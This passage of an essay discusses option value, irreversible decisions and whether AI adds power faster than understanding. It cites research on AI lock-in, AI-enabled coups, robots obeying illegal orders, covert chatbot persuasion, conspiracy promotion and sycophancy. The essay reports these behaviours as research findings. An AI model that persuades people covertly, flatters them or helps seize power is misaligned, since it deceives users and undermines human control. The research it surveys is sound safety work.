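| Build now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and build only if the dam is good | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6, minus the cost of delay |
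| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2, minus the cost of delay |

Building now is worth 1.2 on average, which is better than not building. Waiting to learn the truth is better still if the delay costs less than 4.8, the average gain from avoiding a 40% chance of losing 12. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, building now is better whenever delay has any cost.

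*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a general proof that option value is never negative. For a choice between acting and doing nothing, the option value is E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0), where *X* is what the act turns out to be worth and E is the average over all possibilities. The first term is the value of choosing after learning *X*, and the second is the value of choosing before. In the example they are 6 and 1.2. The difference can't be negative because someone who learns *X* can always ignore it and choose as she would have anyway.

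Henry proved that even planners who are indifferent to risk make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain outcomes with their averages. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had made this substitution.

The option value depends on how hard the act is to undo. If the government could remove a bad dam and restore the valley for a total loss of 2, building now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, and waiting would be better only if the loss from delay were less than 0.8. The option value also depends on how accurate the study is. In the irreversible case, a study that is right 80% of the time would justify a loss from delay of up to 2.64. A study that is right 55% of the time would be worthless, because the government should build the dam whatever the result.

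A government that does not realise how little it knows will also undervalue waiting. If it is 95% sure that the dam is good, it thinks learning the truth is worth only 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, although the true figure is 4.8. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports that people in a laboratory chose more reversible positions when they expected more information, but they knew they had something to learn.

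Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Sometimes people can learn only by acting, and then a small trial lets them learn before they commit fully. Suppose a ministry could introduce a policy in one of ten similar towns, with the same odds and a tenth of the stakes. The trial itself is worth 0.12 on average. If it reveals whether the policy is good, the other nine towns add 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, for a total of 5.52, minus whatever those towns lose by waiting.

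### Learning what one wants

The dam could turn out badly because it fails or because people regret it. Suppose there is a 75% chance that it works as the engineers promise and, independently, an 80% chance that people will be glad to have given up the valley for it. The dam is worth 10 if both happen, which again has a 60% chance, and −12 otherwise.

| What the government learns by waiting | Value before the cost of delay | Waiting wins if delay costs less than |
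|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0 |
| Whether people will be glad of the dam | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Whether the dam will work | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Both | 6.0 | 4.8 |

In the third row, for example, the government builds only if it learns that the dam will work, which happens three times in four. It then has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 12, for an average gain of 5.6. Even after the engineers have settled their question, finding out what people want is worth another 1.8. Similarly, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) argues that uncertainty about what people will value in future can be a powerful reason to conserve nature, and that in some conditions this uncertainty is equivalent to discounting future benefits less.

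But people who wait often learn less about what they want than about the world. After another ten years in the valley, the families would have better data on floods, but they still wouldn't know whether they would enjoy the new town. They could find out by renting a house there for a winter or asking people who had already moved. The Facebook users who left for four weeks seem to have learned something of this kind, and they could go back, whereas nobody can try out having a first child in the same way.

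Waiting also has no option value where there is nothing to learn. If neither law nor music is the better career for someone, ten more years of research into the two professions will not show that one is. If a government waits thirty years, it will learn what the next generation wants, which may differ from what the present one would have wanted on reflection. As with the choice to become a vampire, someone has to decide how much weight the later preferences deserve.

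### How AI could make decisions last

Most governments can repeal a bad law, and most regimes eventually fall. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They consider a feature of the future locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, which includes cases where a ruler could change course but almost certainly never will.

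They begin with the reasons past regimes have not lasted. Foreign armies defeated some of them, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. Leaders died and their successors had different views. New technologies such as the printing press helped new ideas to spread. Soldiers and officials rebelled, or did nothing to stop those who did. AI could remove these causes if three things were possible:

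1. An institution can preserve its goal exactly. Digital copies need not decay, and a stored AI system could apply the goal to situations its founders never imagined, which a written constitution cannot do.
2. AI systems can carry out the goal faithfully, even as they learn. The institution could restart untouched copies of the original system and use them to check the newer ones.
3. The institution can survive disasters and enemies. It could keep copies of everything in many places and watch anyone who might build a rival.

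Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second, because nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, and because they cannot rule out every way those goals might drift. The third step assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. They claim that all this is feasible, without claiming that it is likely.

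One proposed remedy for drift is for an institution to forbid any philosophical argument or new technology that might change its mind. This is especially worrying if the institution starts with a mistaken goal, because it could then neither discover that the goal was wrong nor replace it.

MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, describes seven developments that could make early decisions last.

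| Development | How it could make a decision last | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run institutions | AI enforces a constitution indefinitely | AI that keeps its original goals |
| Immortality | The same rulers, or copies of them, stay in power | An end to ageing, or a way to copy minds |
| Designed successors | Rulers choose what later generations will value | Precise control over the values of AI systems or children |
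| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | A way to edit beliefs precisely |
| Very advanced technology | No new invention upsets the existing order | Few important discoveries left to make |
| Concentrated power | No rival can force a change | One country or group far ahead of all others |
| Strong defence | Whoever holds territory keeps it | Defence that stays easier than attack, perhaps between star systems |

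These are speculative to different degrees. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and automated enforcement of a ruler's orders is an extension of that. Nobody knows how to copy a mind or edit a belief, or how much remains to be discovered. Immortality may also matter less than it seems. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four more years.

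MacAskill argues that a regime would not need all these technologies at the start. It might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". At this rate it could last a million years after only 17 steps. But a regime with a 90% chance of completing each step would have only a 17% chance of completing them all, while one with a 99% chance at each step would have an 84% chance. The argument therefore works only if the regime becomes very reliable quite early, which the technologies in the table are supposed to make possible.

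In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill writes that he is "not very confident" that such events will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to deserve a great deal of work. He puts the chance that AI will start a period of explosive progress within ten years at more than one in three. A reader objected that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight or evolve, so the future would not be settled. MacAskill would presumably answer that one of them might win, or that strong defences might make the division between them permanent, but both are further assumptions.

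Even without a dictator, a decision can also become hard to undo. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could program their automated armies to enforce a treaty. This could prevent wars, because each side could trust the other to keep its word. But the treaty might stay in force even if both countries came to regret it. The ability to bind themselves permanently is dangerous for people who often misjudge what they want.

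Some permanence may still be desirable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect option value by fixing how people make decisions while leaving the decisions themselves open.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, laws and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In 1930, for example, hardly anyone used CFCs, so giving them up would have been easy, but nobody knew they damage the ozone layer. By 1974, when scientists discovered this, whole industries relied on them.

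Collingridge's dilemma makes it harder to follow the advice to wait and learn. People learn about the effects of a technology largely by using it, but using it also makes it hard to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a related "pacing problem", in which digital technologies develop faster than the laws and social norms that govern them. They expect rapid AI progress to make this problem much worse.

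Suppose a hospital replaces its booking clerks with a program. In the first year, returning to the old system would cost 1 unit, but the hospital has no evidence of a fault. By the tenth year, it knows that the program neglects certain patients and will do 15 units of harm if this continues. By then the clerks have gone and every department depends on the program, so replacing it would cost 20 units. Managers who compare the two figures will keep the program even though they know it is harming patients.

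Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct later and keeping alternatives available. If the hospital had spent 3 on keeping a few trained clerks, and this had cut the cost of replacement to 8, it would have gained 7 by fixing the fault. The clerks are worth their cost if the chance of such a fault is above 3/7, or about 43%, even though they may look like a waste every year the program works.

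### When people die waiting

In the dam example, the valley stays as it is while the government learns. In many other cases, the situation gets worse during the wait, and some of the losses are as permanent as anything the government might do. For example, patients may die while regulators study a new drug that might have saved them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day, and he hopes that such AI could cure disease and ageing. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once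 raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if *p* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense in this model if safety research is reducing the risk. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more expected life than would be lost to deaths during that year. In Bostrom's formula, this happens when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch at once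 even at a risk of 95%, for the same reason that waiting loses in the dam example when the government learns nothing.

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. This matters a great deal, because extinction would also prevent every later life, whereas a few years' delay would do future people little harm. He notes that his 2003 work found that, when future generations are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His results also change if people care less about distant years of life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 50% risk that research cannot reduce is a reason never to launch.

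In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation ignores what people prefer. Most people would probably refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Premise 1 complicates the objection, because nobody has lived for 1,000 years and people's views about it may be poor guides to how they would feel. But the same ignorance makes it harder for anyone else to judge on their behalf that the gamble is good.

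Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the AI system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most when they have the real system to test. If safety tests are informative, the best plan is to launch soon if the system passes and delay if it fails. This is the Arrow and Fisher result in another form, and the plan depends on people being willing to act on the tests. The pause also offers a way around Collingridge's dilemma, because it comes when people can study the technology but do not yet depend on it.

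### When others will not wait

Waiting may achieve little if somebody else acts. Suppose a rival country might use a new technology before anyone knows whether it is safe. If the technology is good, the rival keeps the benefits, and if it is bad, each country loses 12. The expected value of waiting is then −4.8 if the rival goes first and 6 if it does not. Acting now has an expected value of 1.2. Even if delay has no other downside, waiting is better only if the chance that the rival goes first is below about 44%.

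An agreement that both sides can check would lower that chance. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres are idle. A company with a lead could also pause by itself until a competitor caught up. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to secret or military projects, or computing power might build up and make later progress more sudden. A pause meant to keep options open could also cause lock-in if the body enforcing it became oppressive or the pause turned into a permanent ban.

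MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some choices will arrive whether or not anyone is ready. They imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade, and illustrate this by speeding up the past tenfold. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People would not think any faster in such a decade, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

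The forecast of a compressed century is uncertain, but the difficulty it raises would also arise if change were slower. Countries might have to make decisions about new weapons, the legal rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space within a few years of one another. If a country delays a decision about drones, its rivals may build drone armies first, and early rules may become precedents that are hard to change. People also can't leave every such decision to wiser AI in future, since someone may use less advanced AI to seize power before wiser AI exists.

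Other decisions can wait if people agree to delay them before anyone acts. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send spacecraft to settle other star systems. The first settlers might be able to hold a star system indefinitely, so the initial division could be permanent. The nearest stars will still be there in fifty years, and by then people may have a better idea of who should own them.

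## Whether AI adds power faster than understanding

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and AI can already do some of the learning for them. Premise 5 is that AI nevertheless adds power faster than understanding. The claim that powerful institutions are now *especially* hazardous depends largely on this premise, because if understanding kept up, AI would make institutions wiser as well as more powerful.

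### More decisions and fewer mistakes in each

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI system that makes each decision more accurate and lets the agency make far more of them.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 2,000 |
| Right decisions | 900 | 98,000 |

Anyone who deals with the agency is now one-fifth as likely to suffer a mistake, but the agency makes 20 times as many mistakes because it makes 100 times as many decisions. To keep the number of mistakes at 100, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.1%.

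The agency also makes about 109 times as many right decisions. Suppose a right decision does 1 unit of good, a wrong one does *c* units of harm, and nothing happens to people whose cases the agency never reaches. The expansion is then worthwhile if 98,000 − 2,000*c* is greater than 900 − 100*c*, so *c* must be below about 51. A wrong decision about a bus pass probably doesn't do 51 times as much harm as a right one does good, but a wrong decision to take a child into care might.

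These figures don't account for correcting mistakes afterward. If an appeals office can correct 200 mistakes a year, it used to be able to correct every mistake, but now it leaves 1,800 uncorrected. AI could help with appeals too, but only if the system that checks a decision doesn't have the same faults as the system that made it.

The harm from mistakes also depends on whether they occur together. If each decision has a separate 2% chance of being wrong, the agency will nearly always make between 1,900 and 2,100 mistakes a year. Suppose instead that every decision depends on one software rule, which has a 2% chance of being wrong each year. The average is still 2,000 mistakes a year, but the agency makes none in 98 years out of 100 and gets all 100,000 cases wrong in the other two.

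Shared mistakes are easier to find than scattered ones, which an inspector has to track down one at a time. If she opened 20 files in a bad year, she would see the same fault in every one, and the agency could fix the rule once. But if the agency has already acted on all 100,000 decisions and can't reverse them, the shared mistake is a catastrophe. Robodebt's averaging rule was a shared mistake that critics found early, but the government kept applying it.

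AI makes shared mistakes more likely because many copies of one model do work that many different people used to do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, gives this as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. Claude could repeat an error across many conversations, and the error could be harder to correct than one person's.

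### Fewer people who can refuse

Askell and colleagues also write that anyone who seizes power illegitimately has needed "many hands". Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to carry out policies and citizens had to comply. If enough of them refused, the attempt failed. AI could do their work and make their refusal irrelevant, as Amodei also feared.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this might happen. In one scenario, a country threatened by a rival rushes to replace its soldiers with robots. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Nobody needs to be planning a coup when the robots are introduced. The report assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and armies and governments that rely on it.

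A large group of people is a strong check partly because its members decide separately. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 soldiers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If 100 robots run the same software, which has a 5% chance of refusing, the order succeeds 95% of the time. Real soldiers influence one another, so the difference is smaller in practice. Forethought advises armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of the independence between decisions.

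Askell and colleagues want Anthropic's model, Claude, to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. If the training works, Claude could refuse more dependably than frightened conscripts. But their document covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. A ruler could also build a model or buy one from a developer with no such policy.

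These proposals mostly address people who take power on purpose, and they protect less against honest mistakes. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Askell and colleagues ask whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can hold the actor to account, and whether the actor works in the open. A lawful ministry that openly pursued a mistaken policy could pass all three tests. Claude might still raise concerns about the harm, but Askell and colleagues want it to stay close to conventional behaviour for now, partly because it often cannot see the wider situation.

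People who carry out orders also learn things that their superiors do not know, so a hospital that replaces its booking clerks with AI loses a source of information as well as possible objectors. Still, it would be wrong to idealise such workers, since millions of people following orders helped to kill China's sparrows.

### Less time to check

AI adds to power most plainly by increasing speed. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could perhaps afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, each doing at least a month's thinking in a day.

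Even much slower systems would strain the people formally in charge. Suppose one official has to approve all the benefits agency's decisions and works eight hours a day for 250 days a year. She had two hours for each decision when there were 1,000 a year, but with 100,000 she has only 72 seconds. She could instead examine four decisions a day properly and let the rest through. She would find about 20 mistakes a year, enough to estimate the error rate and spot a fault that affected everyone, but nearly 2,000 people would still get wrong decisions that nobody noticed.

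### Persuading people to agree

An institution that can persuade people to support it has less need to overrule them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

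| Human persuaders | How many | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then spent another eight hours studying what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

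AI was more persuasive than coached debaters largely because it said more. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People tended to change their views more when they were given more claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants who were told more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to suspect it.

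When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. A 1.9-point effect could still decide a close vote if a campaign could get enough people to talk with the AI.

The hard part of AI persuasion may be getting people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues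 conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence that AI was changing minds on a large scale and found none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in real life, but adds that people understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. Some institutions can also demand attention that a political campaign has to win. For example, an employer could require all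 staff to discuss a new policy with a chatbot.

Persuasion can increase understanding if what people hear is true. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when the model merely supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, as when it was told to persuade. But facts can also mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and people trusted AI more after the version that argued for the conspiracy.

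Costello and colleagues found that the model became much worse at promoting conspiracies when they told it to say only accurate things, and that a later correction could undo the damage. This is encouraging for countering deliberate lies, but less so when an institution is sincerely wrong, because accurate statements can support a bad policy. For example, a chatbot could have promoted China's 1958 campaign to kill sparrows by accurately telling farmers that sparrows eat grain, without mentioning that they also eat insects that damage crops.

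### Forecasting as well as the professionals

An institution that persuades so well needs to know what its policies will do, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with a team of professional human forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the scores of the best bots as a team. A negative score means the humans were ahead.

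| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was so small that chance could easily explain it. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Quality mattered more than numbers among the bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten bots.

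de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes similar results elsewhere. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. In August AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but he had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

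Bots that forecast as well as professionals are a real gain for institutions, few of which employ professional forecasters. A town council could ask for forecasts of a hundred possible plans in an afternoon. But human experts did little better than chance when forecasting about five years ahead, and nobody can tell whether bots do better at that range until the outcomes are known.

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but a minister needs to know what would happen if she acted. The nearest test of this is having AI predict experimental results. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so the model had not just memorised the answers. GPT-4 was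 less accurate on megastudies, which are large trials that compare many interventions, and it tended to overestimate the size of effects, as human experts do.

A survey experiment usually measures what people say within minutes of reading something. An AI that can predict those answers could help a ministry word a letter, but success at this is much weaker evidence that AI can predict how people will behave years after a change in the law.

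### Choosing which experiments to run

When nobody can predict what an action will do, a good experiment may be the quickest way to find out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose machine learning experiments, using eight research problems such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested described an experiment, a separate AI program coded and ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, gave each problem to at least two of them, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

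One study measured how much computing time human experts and AI models needed to reach the same score. If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human one. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

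The quality of the models' final results grew more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest humans repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely did so. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found useful combinations and modifications of known methods, but no submission had a component that was new to the literature.

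TasteVal gave the models a fixed problem and a clear score. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts always had a score to work with. Still, the drop is what one would expect if models learn fastest when they get feedback on their performance.

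AI is also improving at predicting the results of such experiments, though not very fast. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models 1,173 descriptions of experiments and asked them to predict each experiment's score. The best model had closed about half the gap in accuracy between naively guessing that the next score would equal the last and making the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

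Choosing which problem deserves an experiment is harder to score. In August 2026, Anthropic published a benchmark in which the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time and AI models about 60%, while guessing would score 50%. The answers came from other researchers' opinions, so a model's choice could differ from them and still be right. Even so, AI seems better at answering questions than at choosing them.

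### Advice that people follow without understanding

AI adds to an institution's understanding only if the people in charge use it well. In 2024 the psychologist Philipp Schoenegger, with Tetlock and others, asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with the help of AI. Some used an assistant that followed the methods of superforecasters, and others used one designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. They gained about as much from the overconfident assistant as from the other, so they may not have been good at telling sound advice from unsound.

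Better performance can also make people overconfident. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test. They scored three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately.

Having a person check an AI's answers is the usual safeguard, but it can make the answers worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, probably because people overruled it at the wrong times. As AI improves, there will be more decisions that it makes better without a person.

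People can learn when to trust an AI assistant if they find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which an assistant was either helpful or unhelpful in earlier rounds, then argued for a wrong answer in the last ones. It persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation, and 17% when it could only show a fixed hint. People who had learned the correct answers after earlier rounds were more likely to believe an assistant that had been helpful than one that had been unhelpful. Among people who had not learned them, the assistant's record made no difference, and a previously unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time in conversation.

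This is awkward for governments, because they learn the results of their largest decisions late or never. Feedback can also lead people to trust a system too much. In conversation, the assistant that had proved helpful persuaded 67% of people who had received feedback to accept a wrong answer. An official who has seen a system decide correctly 98 times out of 100 will reasonably trust it, and will then be less alert when it is wrong.

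Some advice changes what people do without teaching them much. Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly chose some to discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to spend less. The conversations changed people's planned and actual spending, but largely didn't change their uncertainty about inflation or their understanding of the economics.

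The advice may have been good for each household, but if millions followed it in the same month, shops would lose customers and some of those households would lose income. This is another case of shared mistakes, and it could happen without any institution choosing it.

### Finding out what people want

AI can help people discover what they have in common. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement through free and rational discussion. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner.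 Members then criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

The studies involved 5,734 people, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Views within groups often moved closer together after the discussion. The successful statements reflected dissenters' views as well as the majority's. An online assembly whose members matched the British population produced similar results.

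The human mediators were ordinary participants who earned a bonus for writing good statements, so the result does not show that AI is better than a professional mediator. The machine is also still subject to Arrow's theorem, because it needs a rule for combining rankings. But its draft statements can include options that nobody had proposed, such as a dam that lets fish pass, and one of these may be acceptable to everyone. A ministry could use the same method with thousands of small groups, which human mediators could not do.

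A statement a group accepts may still fall short of what its members would want if they knew more. The AI mediator can also influence the views it collects. In the voice conversations that *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) analyses, AI shifted people's opinions even without instructions to persuade them, and it shifted those who disagreed with it most. If people form some of their preferences while answering questions, an AI interviewer speaking to a whole country could push everyone in the same direction, and the survey would record the result as public opinion.

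Ordinary chatbots often tell people what they already think. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), flattering chatbots endorse users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than people judging the same situation do, and users trust these chatbots more and prefer them. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested such flattery on 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. In experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues with more than 3,000 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their political opinions and more certain of them.

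If a user wants to save a friendship but also wants to hear that she is right, a chatbot may only tell her that she is right. She will probably still rate the conversation highly. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that risked leading them to false beliefs or to actions that conflicted with their own values. A company that uses these ratings to improve its chatbot is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target.

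Developers can choose differently. Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people "see more wisely and truly by their own lights", and to avoid encouraging them to depend on AI when they have no good reason to. Whether companies will accept lower ratings in return depends on commercial considerations as much as technical ones.

AI could also make it easier to learn from other people's experience. If a family were deciding whether to move to a new town, a system could collect thousands of reports from families who had already made such a move and pick out those from similar families. This would help the family predict how they would feel after moving, but they would still have to decide which values to judge the move by.

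### Whether understanding keeps up

No single unit measures both power and understanding, so nobody can show that one is growing twice as fast as the other. The two also overlap, because a model that chooses machine-learning experiments well contains some knowledge of the world and helps its owner build a more powerful model.

Premise 5 looks too strong as a claim about all knowledge of the world. AI forecasters went from far behind the professionals to roughly level with them in about a year, and an institution could use them to test its plans. The premise is more convincing for large, new policies with slow effects. AI can send 100,000 letters in an afternoon, but it can't speed up consequences that take ten years to appear, and the institution may have changed a great deal before it has any results to learn from.

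Premise 5 has stronger support when it is about what people want. The Habermas Machine is a promising tool, but people have to choose to use it, while flattery comes with products that millions of people already enjoy. The larger obstacle is that there is no outcome against which to score judgments about what people should want. A forecaster finds out within a few months whether it rained or a minister resigned, and a model in TasteVal is scored within hours. No comparable result shows what a family should want from its new life, and asking the family later may only reveal that the move has changed them.

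The benefits agency's error rate has the same problem. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and the easiest standard is whether the system followed the agency's rules. By that standard, the Dutch tax office would have made no mistakes if it had demanded every euro its all-or-nothing rule required from every family with an incomplete form.

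## Other explanations of the hazard, and who should hold power

The Dutch tax office could have ruined just as many families if the ministers in charge had known what it was doing and had not cared, or had cared but feared losing votes to politicians who promised to be tougher on fraud. In either case, better information would not have saved the families. Some writers therefore think ignorance is the wrong explanation of why powerful institutions are dangerous. Others accept that people are ignorant but disagree about what follows from it.

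### Bad aims

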